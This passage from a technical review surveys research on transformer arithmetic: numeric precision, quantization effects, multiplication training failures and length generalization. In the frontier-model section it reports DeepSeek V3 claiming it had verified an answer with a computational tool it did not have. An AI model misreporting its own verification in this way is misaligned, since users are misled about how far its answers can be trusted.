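The choice is harder to defend when it is used to distinguish two real formats. In the small-model experiment bfloat16 is the low-precision format, but in the Llama experiment it is the standard one. The 2023 study had counted both 16 and 32 bits as logarithmic. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) treats precisions that differ by a constant factor as the same regime, and float32 has exactly twice as many bits as bfloat16. The inputs were also short enough that bfloat16 would qualify as logarithmic, since two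 32-digit numbers and their sum take about 100 tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of 100 is less than 7.

The theorems therefore do not predict that float32 will succeed at a given length where bfloat16 fails. A theory of real formats would have to count individual bits. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) does this for a simpler problem, deciding whether two bit strings are equal.

Low precision can also worsen a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the task. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that running the small language model Pythia-70M in bfloat16 raised its average prediction loss from 4.55 to 6.68. The model gives every possible next token a score, and these scores shared a large offset (median 1,061), while the top two typically differed by only 0.73. Near 1,061, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart, so rounding erases the difference. Keeping the bfloat16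 weights but doing the arithmetic in float32 brought the loss back to 4.56.

### How digit grouping changes the task

Grouping digits has a large effect on trained models, although it doesn't affect the theorems. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0, while the theory's tokenizer would give 1, 000 and 000. When digits are grouped from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the number. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, regrouped the input from the right without retraining the model. Accuracy on adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, a bigger change than Feng and colleagues found between 16-bit and 4-bit weights.

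The size of the output tokens also determines how much a model must calculate in one pass. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and varied the input and output tokens separately. The numbers ran from the units digit upwards, so a model writing single digits could work out one column at a time. The averages below are for the five best checkpoints of each kind:

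| Input tokens | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| single digits | single digits | 100% |
| whole numbers | single digits | 98.6% |
| single digits | whole numbers | 98.9% |
| whole numbers | whole numbers | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format causes the difference, and their training curves support this. The input format seems to matter too, because when the input was in single digits, whole-number outputs were almost as accurate as single-digit outputs. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that, just before the answer, models that wrote single digits had internally computed only the first digit, while models that wrote whole numbers had computed all three.

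Differences in how language models split numbers complicate comparisons between them. Qwen 2 writes one digit at a time and Llama 3 writes up to three, so the same sum requires different calculations per forward pass. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that about 10% reported how the models split numbers.

### Quantized models on mathematical problems

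Most newer evidence on quantization comes from word problems and competition mathematics, where models write out their steps. The direct-answer theorems do not cover this setting. Li and colleagues compared 4-bit weights with a method that stores both weights and activations in 8 bits:

| Model | GSM8K: original | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations | MATH: original | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights and activations |
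|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 50.7% | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 72.5% | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.2% | 61.1% | 68.5% | 43.7% | 25.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.4% | 27.1% | 41.6% | 24.0% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

4-bit weights with 16-bit activations did more harm than 8-bit activations. This suggests that the losses came from inaccurate weights, which small models tolerate badly, rather than from a lack of room for running totals, which would have made 8-bit activations more harmful. The evidence is not decisive, because hardware often accumulates products in a wider format than the one it stores them in. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) treats the accumulator's width as a separate resource.

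Below 4 bits, larger models lose accuracy too. In *Any-Rate* (2026), reducing Llama-3.1-8B from 2.5 to 2 bits per weight cut its GSM8K score from 37.0% to 6.1%. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell only from 71.4% to 61.4%. The contrast looks somewhat larger than it is because guessing gets a quarter of HellaSwag questions right and almost no GSM8K questions. A GSM8K answer also depends on a long series of tokens, and one wrong digit can make it wrong.

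The loss in accuracy depends on the number format as well as the number of bits. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) compares two 4-bit formats, one with evenly spaced values and one with powers of two. The power-of-two format scored about 15 to 25 points lower on mathematics and code.

Marking rules can affect scores even more. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a 4-bit and a 5-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.4% and 79.1% on GSM8K when the marker accepted answers in any format. Under strict format rules, they scored 14.5% and 37.7%. The gap under strict rules comes mostly from how the models presented their answers and very little from calculation.

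Some variation between runs comes from the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one bfloat16 reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the type and number of processors and the batch size, even though the model always chose the most likely token. The order in which a processor adds numbers affects rounding, which can change which token is most likely, and one different token early on can change the rest of a solution.

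Rounding errors could affect addition mainly through the carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that language models represent a carry as a continuous quantity, and that errors cluster where it is near the threshold between two carry values. Extra noise from quantization would push more sums across the threshold, although the study did not test this. Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small language models 16,991 multiplication problems and found that when small Qwen models got a low-order digit wrong, the wrong digit usually had the correct parity. Only the higher-order digits tended to be off by one, as expected from a carry error.

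## Why training fails on multi-digit multiplication

The width bounds for multiplication concern numbers that grow without limit, but small transformers already fail on products of two four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to training by comparing models with the same architecture of two layers with four attention heads each. One model learned from questions and answers alone. Another also saw written steps during training, which Bai and colleagues removed a few at a time until none were left. In testing, every model had to answer directly.

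| Training | Layers | Products fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 2 | under 1% |
| Questions and answers | 12 | under 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus a loss for the running value | 2 | 99% |

The training set had 80,800 products, about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible. Even after 60 passes through this data, the ordinary two-layer model scored only about 1% on it. So the model failed to fit the training data, rather than memorizing the answers and failing to generalize.

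The model got about 81% of the digits right. If errors were independent and equally likely in each of the answer's eight digits, about 19% of the products would be fully correct. The actual share was much lower, which suggests that a few particular digits were wrong almost every time.

### Removing the written steps

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the gradual removal of steps. Its example is 12 × 34. The written solution multiplies 12 by 4 to get 48 and by 30 to get 360, then adds the two to get 408. Every number is written with its units digit first, so 408 becomes 8 0 4.

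| Stage | Input | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model must produce the same answer with one fewer written token. By stage 6, its training examples look just like those of an ordinary direct-prediction model, but its weights start from a solution that already works with one more token.

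Removing a token changes what the model has to predict, which made training unstable, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) after each removal. They also removed more tokens than the schedule required in about 2% of cases, to prepare the model for the next stage. Accuracy was lower when they left out either measure, removed tokens from the end instead of the beginning, or removed 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. Bai and colleagues also removed 8 per pass, and their model reached 100% accuracy after 13 passes.

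Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model with 117 million parameters, and 808,000 training examples for each problem size:

| Digits | Trained without steps | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

With 11-digit numbers, the model still needed to write out some of the steps. The method also helped less on GSM8K word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, scored 51% after training that gradually removed the steps, compared with 38% after training without steps and 68% when it wrote them out.

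### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a(i) and b(j). Long multiplication then works column by column:

- The column sum s(k) adds up all products a(i) × b(j) with i + j = k.
- The running value is v(k) = s(k) + r(k−1), where r(k−1) is the carry from the column to the right. The first column has no carry.
- The answer digit c(k) is the remainder of v(k) after division by 10.
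- The new carry r(k) is v(k) divided by 10, rounded down.

For 234 × 567 = 132678, the columns are:

| Column k | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Digit pairs that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×7 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3×7 + 4×6 | 45 | 2 | 47 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2×7 + 3×6 + 4×5 | 52 | 4 | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2×6 + 3×5 | 27 | 5 | 32 | 2 | 8 |
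| 4 | 2×5 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The first digit of the answer can depend on all nine pairs, but it is usually easy to estimate. Any number from 230 to 239 times any number from 560 to 569 lies between 128,800 and 135,991, so the first digit is 1 whatever the units digits are. Knowing the product's approximate size is almost no help with the middle digits, which require an exact running value. As with parity, a model that has found only some of the digit pairs predicts these digits little better than one that has found none. With two four-digit numbers, column 3 has four products of its own, and ten pairs can affect its digit.

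Writing out intermediate steps does not remove this difficulty if the model must still do the whole addition in one step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with about 10.6 million parameters reliably learned the partial products but failed when they had to add up to nine terms at once. The steps Bai and colleagues used avoid this by including a running total after each addition.

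### What the successful model computes

Bai and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models used the digit pairs that each column needs. First, they replaced one input digit at random and measured how much the model's score for each answer digit changed. They used 1,000 examples for each combination of input digit and answer digit. In the successful model, the middle answer digits responded to the input digits that should affect them, but many of these links were missing in the ordinary model.

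The second test used a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of the entries in a model's internal vectors. Bai and colleagues trained probes to predict the running value v(k), which contains everything a column needs from the columns to its right. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it.

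The attention patterns suggest how two layers can be enough. The first layer fetches pairs of digits and stores them at positions the model has already passed, and the second layer collects the pairs it needs. To predict the hundreds digit c(2), for example, the second layer looks back at several such positions, including these:

| Position | Digits stored there by the first layer |
|---|---|
| b(0) | a(2) and b(0) |
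| b(2) | a(1) and b(1); a(0) and b(2) |
| c(0) | a(1) and b(0); a(0) and b(1) |

These are the three products in column 2 and the two in column 1. Bai and colleagues were less certain how the model gets the remaining product, a(0) × b(0), which has little effect on this digit.

An attention head stores a weighted average of two digit vectors. When plotted, the averages for the 100 possible pairs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster is a small copy of the overall arrangement. The average identifies the pair, but a later part of the network still has to compute the product.

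The model represents digits with periodic functions. Bai and colleagues could largely reconstruct its internal values for a digit n from a constant, sine and cosine pairs that repeat every ten and every five digits, and a term that alternates between even and odd. Periodic functions suit multiplication because each answer digit is a remainder after division by 10. When they plotted the final vectors, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The ordinary model showed no such pattern.

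The six functions explained 84% of the variation in the input vectors, 95% in the weights of the last feed-forward network and 99% in the final vectors. They would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, because subtracting the average leaves five functions to fit nine degrees of freedom. The 84% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but the 99% is strong evidence. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit with all frequencies included, but any ten numbers can be fitted perfectly that way.

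A separate code for parity could explain why wrong digits from small Qwen models usually had the correct parity in tests by Bolton and colleagues. Among Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the correct parity, compared with about 44% expected by chance. On the prism, such an error stays on the same pentagon. Llama and Gemma models of similar size kept the correct parity no more often than chance.

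### The order of learning and a loss for the running value

Under ordinary training, the model learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, then the hundreds digit, and never learned the other four. Errors on those four still produced adjustments to the weights, but the adjustments stopped reducing the error. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help, although much better weights exist elsewhere. The 12-layer model stopped improving in the same way.

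Other arithmetic tasks show similarly uneven progress. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that transformers multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit learned the digits of the product semi-independently. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that models learned the digits in the reverse of the order people follow to work out a sum. The pattern persisted when the model grew from 10 million to 100 million parameters.

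If the ordinary model fails because it never finds the running value, then training it to represent that value should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and added its squared error to the usual training loss:

total loss = loss on the answer digits + λ × average of (predicted running value − v(k))²

The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. The two-layer model now got 99% of products right without training on any written steps. As before, it learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards, with c(5) last. Its attention formed a similar structure of stored pairs, but one head also attended to all the required digits at once.

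This experiment supports the diagnosis better than the probes do, because changing the training removed the failure. But the running value is the intermediate result that a person would write down, so the model still received step-by-step help, through the loss instead of the text.

### A space between the digits

Changing the input format can be enough for a model to learn multiplication, without any help on intermediate results. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer models with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, written with the highest digit first. With a space token between neighbouring digits, three training runs scored 89%, 80% and 78%. Without the spaces, the model scored 1% and never improved on the middle digits, even over 200,000 training steps, twice as many as with the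 spaces.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the model a position used only to predict the next digit. Without spaces, the same vector has to represent one digit and predict another. The cause is still uncertain, because the spaces also add computation and the compact format had only one training run. Distance between the digits probably doesn't explain the difference, since the spaces roughly double it.

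Satariyan and colleagues tested what these positions contain by copying the internal vector at a space from one example to another. The two examples usually had the same column sum but different carries, 5 in the first and 10 in the second. If the vector contains the carry, the predicted digit should change to match the carry of the first example. For column 3, this happened in 46% of cases after the third layer and 84% after the fifth. Because the column sums usually matched, these results don't show whether the vector holds the carry alone or the running value, which Bai and colleagues trained their model to predict.

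The model represents carry values as angles on a circle, and it arranges digits in a circle too. Most of its remaining errors are off by one, which a slightly wrong angle for either the carry or the digit would produce.

### What a failed test can establish

Two-layer transformers are large enough for four-digit multiplication, since the architecture that failed with ordinary training in Bai and colleagues' experiments reaches 100% with different training. Adding layers did not help their ordinary models, but larger models have done better elsewhere. Deng and colleagues list results for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, which scored 80% on this task with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion when answering directly. GPT-2 Small reached 29% with ten times as many training examples as Bai and colleagues used, although it had also been pretrained on ordinary text.

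UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* overstates the failure. It describes models as stuck however long they train, unless their architecture can store and retrieve intermediate results. Bai and colleagues tested 60 passes through one fairly small dataset. Their successful model had the same architecture as the one that failed, so the architecture allowed both to store and retrieve intermediate results.

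Repeated training failures don't prove that an architecture of a given size can't express a solution, because another training method may still work. A single success does prove that it can, at least for the inputs tested. To show that capacity is the problem, researchers need a mathematical bound that applies at the size they tested. Without one, they can at least report accuracy on the training examples and retrain the same model with intermediate results in the loss. The direct-prediction models of Feng and colleagues were never tested this way.

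### Whether the layout is to blame

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to *long-range dependencies*, meaning that an answer digit depends on many digits elsewhere in the sequence. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that these dependencies arise from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a fixed number of layers, rather than from multiplication itself.

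To show this, Wei multiplies binary numbers on a grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product a(i) × b(j), and extra rows of zeros leave room for carries. At every step, each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left. The first column collects these values. Each of its cells keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes as follows:

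| Step | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result, read from the last row to the first, is 1001, which is 9 in binary. Each update depends only on neighbouring cells, so a network that takes a 3 × 3 neighbourhood as input can learn the rule.

Wei's network has 321 parameters and learned from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, it got every tested product right, up to numbers of 4,096 bits, which are 683 times as long as the longest in training and took 4,106 steps. Wei also trained five other networks on the same grid, including three small transformers with 6,625 parameters each and a Mamba model. All of them learned to predict a single step perfectly, but when Wei applied them repeatedly to larger grids, their accuracy fell to zero.

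The results show that multiplication is easy to learn in a suitable form, but the comparison with ordinary transformers is uneven in three ways:

- The grid already contains the product of every pair of digits, and its geometry brings together the products that belong in the same column. The network only has to move and add them. A transformer that reads two numbers in a line has to find the pairs itself, which is the part that the ordinary model of Bai and colleagues failed to learn.
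- The network receives the correct next state as its training target, for random points in the calculation. This resembles training on written steps much more than training on answers.
- The number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, while a transformer that answers directly always has the same number of layers.

The top bit of the product still depends on the lowest bits of the input, and the grid passes that information along in many small steps. Wei accepts this but does not count step-by-step transmission as long-range dependency, so the dispute is partly about what the term means.

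The transformers that failed had the favourable layout, so their failure doesn't show that layout causes the difficulty either. Wei replies that layout and architecture have to match and can't be judged separately. This claim is hard to refute because any failure can count as a mismatch. Wei's experiments also cover only binary numbers. In decimal, the product of two digits can be as large as 81 instead of 1, so the local rule would have to handle many more values.

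The two diagnoses are easier to reconcile than Wei suggests, because Bai and colleagues explain why one kind of training fails on numbers written in a line, while Wei shows that a different representation with different training avoids the problem. Satariyan and colleagues' use of spaces supports the more modest claim that layout matters, since their models still had to find every digit pair from questions and answers alone.

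### Long multiplication in frontier models

Large language models usually write out their working when they multiply, so we can learn little from their results about what a single pass through the layers can do. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 five worked examples in the prompt, it solved 77% of 4-digit by 4-digit multiplications with written steps and 4% without them. It solved no 9-digit by 9-digit multiplications with or without written steps.

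The best models now do much better. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, tests models five times on each of seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the largest product in May 2025, but the marking program had rounded the expected answer, so the comparison with that earlier result is unreliable.

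The sample is also small. Assuming independent errors, a model that gets 95% of such products right would have about a 17% chance of a perfect score. Seven fixed products can't show how accuracy varies across pairs of numbers. The last product is also distinctive enough that a model may already have seen its answer.

Solutions from 2025 show how written steps go wrong. *Are LLMs Any Good at Mental Math* quotes one in which the model uses a sound method but carries it out badly. It correctly replaces 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766, but then writes 98,766 as 100,000 − 12,234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. It makes further mistakes in a multiplication and in the final subtraction. DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had checked an answer with a "reliable computational tool", which it did not have.

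Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a much larger test, with 10,000 problems given as text and images, and as audio where possible. They measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. The accuracy of the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models fell steeply as this number rose, and was often near zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the errors came from calculation.

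On that scale, the largest product in the informal test scores 324, well beyond the point where most of Balter and colleagues' models failed. Newer models probably account for much of the difference, since the larger test included older ones such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. How much working the models wrote could also contribute.

Models are also getting better at answering without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests that allow no written reasoning, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. The tests cover many kinds of task, so the results don't show how many digits GPT-6 Astra can multiply in a single pass.

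## Training on short inputs and testing on longer ones

Adding two numbers column by column works the same way for 5 digits as for 500. A model that has learned this procedure should be able to add numbers longer than any in its training data, while a model that relies on patterns specific to the training lengths should fail. Researchers therefore treat accuracy on longer inputs as evidence that a model has learned a procedure that works at least up to the lengths they test.

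Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can learn the right rule and still fail on longer inputs. A common cause is how the model encodes each token's position. With *absolute* position encoding, it learns a separate vector for each position. Suppose it trains on sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits, which take at most 63 tokens including the plus sign, the equals sign and the answer. In a sum of two 30-digit numbers, the answer can run from position 63 to position 93. Training never adjusted the vectors for nearly all of those positions, so the model will probably fail there even if it has learned how to add.

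### Marking each digit's place in its number

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that transformers struggle with long addition because they lose track of which digits belong in the same column. They gave each digit a learned code for its place within its own number, which they call an *Abacus embedding*. They also wrote every number with its units digit first, so 98 + 45 = 143 looks like this:

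| Token | 8 | 9 | + | 5 | 4 | = | 3 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Place in the number | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Digits in the same column have the same code, however long the numbers are. But if counting always started at 1, codes above 21 would never occur in training. During training, the count therefore starts at a random number between 1 and 100, so a two-digit number might get the codes 57 and 58. In testing, the count starts at 1.

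McLeish and colleagues trained each model for 24 hours on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They then tested all combinations of lengths up to 100 digits, counting only exact answers as correct. On sums longer than those in training, a standard transformer with the new codes averaged 92.9%. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when they also added the input again before each layer and ran a block of layers more than once. The best 16-layer arrangement was a block of eight layers run twice.

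Another experiment shows how much the position codes matter. McLeish and colleagues kept the training sums at 20 digits and varied only the highest starting number, from 25 to 100. The higher it was, the longer the sums the models could handle. With a maximum of 101, all five models got at least 95% right on sums of two 120-digit numbers. The trained codes reach no further, because a 21-digit answer that starts at 101 ends at 121, and the sum of two 120-digit numbers can have 121 digits. Testing only the model with the narrowest range might have led to the conclusion that it had never learned to add.

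### Transfer to multiplication and sorting

For multiplication, McLeish and colleagues trained models on numbers with up to 15 digits, running a block of four layers four times. The models were nearly perfect up to the training length, but they did not succeed on longer numbers as the addition models had. The ordinary models of Bai and colleagues got under 1% of four-digit products right. Several differences could explain why McLeish and colleagues' models did so much better within the training lengths, including the place codes, the repeated layers, a training set about 250 times as large, and the mixture of short and long numbers in it.

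In the sorting task, the model reads a list of labelled numbers and writes the labels in ascending order of the numbers. Training lists had up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. The table compares the place codes with FIRE, an encoding based on the distance between tokens:

| Longer test | FIRE | Place codes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
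| Both at once | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The place codes helped when the numbers got longer, because the model then had more digits to align. When the lists got longer, accuracy with the codes was less than half of what FIRE achieved, since aligning digits doesn't solve the problem of sorting more numbers.

### Unseen positions and lost intermediate states

A model might also fail on longer problems because it gradually loses track of an intermediate state. Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, tried to separate this cause from the effect of unseen positions. In one task, the model follows folds in a sheet of paper and works out where a punched hole would appear. In another, it follows shifts of a grid's rows and columns. Training problems had one to four operations on sheets and grids of side 4 or 6. The harder tests had five to eight operations, a side of 8, or both.

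They trained each model with either absolute positions or *rotary position encoding* (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Half of the models also had to predict the exact state after each operation from their internal vectors. This extra training is the method they call ORION. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

| Test | Absolute | Absolute + states | RoPE | RoPE + states |
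|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding, more operations | 2.1% | 2.6% | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| Folding, larger sheet | 17.1% | 17.1% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Folding, both | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Grid, more operations | 9.3% | 6.3% | 57.5% | 59.8% |
| Grid, larger grid | 31.4% | 30.6% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Grid, both | 4.5% | 3.8% | 22.4% | 22.5% |

These figures show that almost all of the improvement on longer programs came from RoPE, although the abstract credits state supervision. State supervision added about two percentage points. In a separate experiment on folding, it added nothing at 3.5 million parameters and 8.2 points at 26 million, so its benefit may grow with model size. Neither method solved the problem of larger sheets and grids.

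Gokul and Meher also argue that the supervised states must be exact, because models trained on random, shuffled or hashed states scored only 3% to 5% on the hardest grid test. But a model with RoPE and no state supervision scored 22.4% on that test, the same as the full method. A control trained for longer without state targets scored 5.0%, close to the result for absolute positions. The control models therefore probably lacked RoPE, which alone would explain their low scores.

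### Repeated passes in place of written steps

RoPE is not always enough for longer inputs. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* uses it in all its models, and an ordinary transformer that writes out its steps still loses accuracy soon after the training length. The researchers compared it with a *looped transformer*, which runs the same three layers repeatedly and does not write any text between passes. They matched each pass to one round of the written solution. For 3×2+6÷3, the model has to predict the following:

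| Pass | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6+6÷3= |
| 2 | 6+2= |
| 3 | 8 |

Each output is padded on the left to the length of the longest round or the input. The training loss combines the error on the final answer with the error on these intermediate outputs. The next pass continues from the model's internal vectors rather than from the predicted text.

The researchers set the number of passes from the size of the problem:

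| Task | Training sizes | Longest test | Number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | up to 15 operators | 25 operators | one per operator |
| ED | up to 30 letters | 40 letters | one per letter of the shorter string |
| LIS | up to 100 numbers | 120 numbers | one per ten numbers |

All models were almost perfect at the training sizes. On larger problems, the looped transformers were much more accurate than the ordinary one in all three tasks. Even a looped transformer trained only on final answers did better than the ordinary model, and matching its passes to written steps improved it further. The researchers publish final-answer accuracy only as graphs, but they report that the step-matched model still predicted more than 90% of individual tokens correctly at the largest sizes. That rate allows many errors, since the table for two 40-letter strings has 1,600 entries.

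The comparison favours the looped model in several ways. When the strings in ED grow from 30 to 40 letters, the input becomes a third longer, but the table the ordinary model has to write grows by 78%. In arithmetic, going from 15 to 25 operators makes the written solution almost three times as long. The ordinary model therefore has to go much further beyond its training lengths than the looped model does. LIS is a fairer test because the table is only as long as the list. The looped model can also attend to both earlier and later tokens, and the researchers set its number of passes, while the ordinary model has to generate its own stop signal.

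### Which written steps extend to longer inputs

Earlier theorems established that written steps let transformers solve problems outside TC0. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved that this advantage disappears if the model must also extend its solution reliably to longer inputs, given standard position encodings and a fixed set of tokens.

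The proof assumes idealized training that chooses the simplest transformer that fits all examples up to some length. This transformer is guaranteed to work on longer inputs if a program in C-RASP, a small language based on counting and comparing counts, can produce the same written steps. Kraus and colleagues showed that C-RASP programs can solve only problems in TC0, even with written steps.

This limit should also apply to the arithmetic task of Feng and colleagues, which uses a fixed set of tokens and lies outside TC0 under the usual conjecture. Their model trained on up to 15 operators and succeeded on 18, which is consistent with the limit because the theorem does not establish how far beyond the training length failure begins.

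One obstacle is copying long strings with repeated parts, where a model can easily lose its place. Kraus and colleagues solve this by putting a unique *signpost* token next to each input item. Earlier researchers had similarly labelled the columns in addition problems with letters, as in a6b7c5.

Another obstacle is finding the current value of a variable that has changed several times. Attention can find all entries about the variable but has trouble picking out the last one. Recording each change with its old and new value solves this. If a variable starts at 0 and the record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, its current value must be 1. The model only has to compare the number of changes in each direction, so the order of the entries doesn't matter.

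With both remedies, transformers in the idealized setting can learn any computation a computer program can carry out and extend it to longer inputs, but the number of available signposts has to grow with the problem's size. In their experiments, Kraus and colleagues started the signposts at random points during training, much as McLeish and colleagues did with place codes.

The researchers trained six-layer models with 25 million parameters on inputs up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. For parity, the improved steps alternate between "even" and "odd", with one more step than there are ones in the input. The string 1101 has three ones, so the model writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. This format worked up to length 60, while a simpler one failed. Signposts also improved results on logical formulas. On rearrangements of five objects, models with signposts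 extended to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes helped further. These results come from the best three of seven random seeds, which the researchers chose using validation examples that included longer inputs, so typical training runs may do worse.

### When written proofs make longer problems harder

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that writing out steps can also reduce accuracy on longer problems. They generated more than 23 million logical statements with proofs and fine-tuned language models from three families to judge whether each statement was true. Some models learned to write the proof first, and others answered directly. They trained the models on proofs up to the median length for each kind of statement and tested them on longer ones.

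| Kind of statement | Variety | Proofs | Better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logical statements | high | shorter | writing the proof |
| Statements using only "if … then" | high | shorter | writing the proof |
| Whether a claim appears in a list joined by "or" | low | longer | direct answer |
| Whether some pigeons must share a hole | low | longest | direct answer |

On the pigeonhole problems, the direct version of a seven-billion-parameter model led by up to 50 percentage points. Models that wrote proofs generally misjudged fewer statements, but they often failed to finish long problems, which also counted as an error.

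Both kinds of problem on which direct answers did better can also be solved quickly without a proof. Attention can check whether a claim appears in a list. Deciding whether each pigeon can have its own hole is a standard matching problem, which algorithms can solve efficiently even when the logical proof is exponentially long. The results therefore show that these particular proofs were a poor procedure for long problems, and a different written procedure might have done better.

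Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one-layer models that had to judge whether one symbol leads to another along one of several separate chains. On distances longer than those in training, the accuracy of models that answered directly fell roughly with the square of the number of chains, while models that wrote steps were unaffected. But to keep fitting the training data as chains got longer, the models that wrote steps needed an embedding dimension that grew with the square of the chain length, compared with linear growth for models that answered directly.

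The design explains why the models with steps did so well on longer distances. Their steps always list the whole chain, and the models have no position codes. Every test example is therefore a reordering of a training example, and the model does the same calculation for both, even though the distance between the symbols is new.

### Allowing some training on longer inputs

Davidovich and Ringel's standard lets a model train on some longer inputs. This makes unseen positions less of a problem, because the model can adjust to them during the extra training. In the graph tasks, they also avoided ordinary positional encodings and marked only special points, such as the start and destination.

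They first trained a model to a target accuracy on small problems, then counted the extra examples it needed to regain that accuracy on larger ones. Under their logarithmic standard, problems 100 times as large may need only twice as many extra examples as problems 10 times as large. The models met this standard on sorting and on a task that required finding an earlier occurrence of a token and repeating what followed it. On matching a three-token string, the models met the standard on average, but individual training runs varied.

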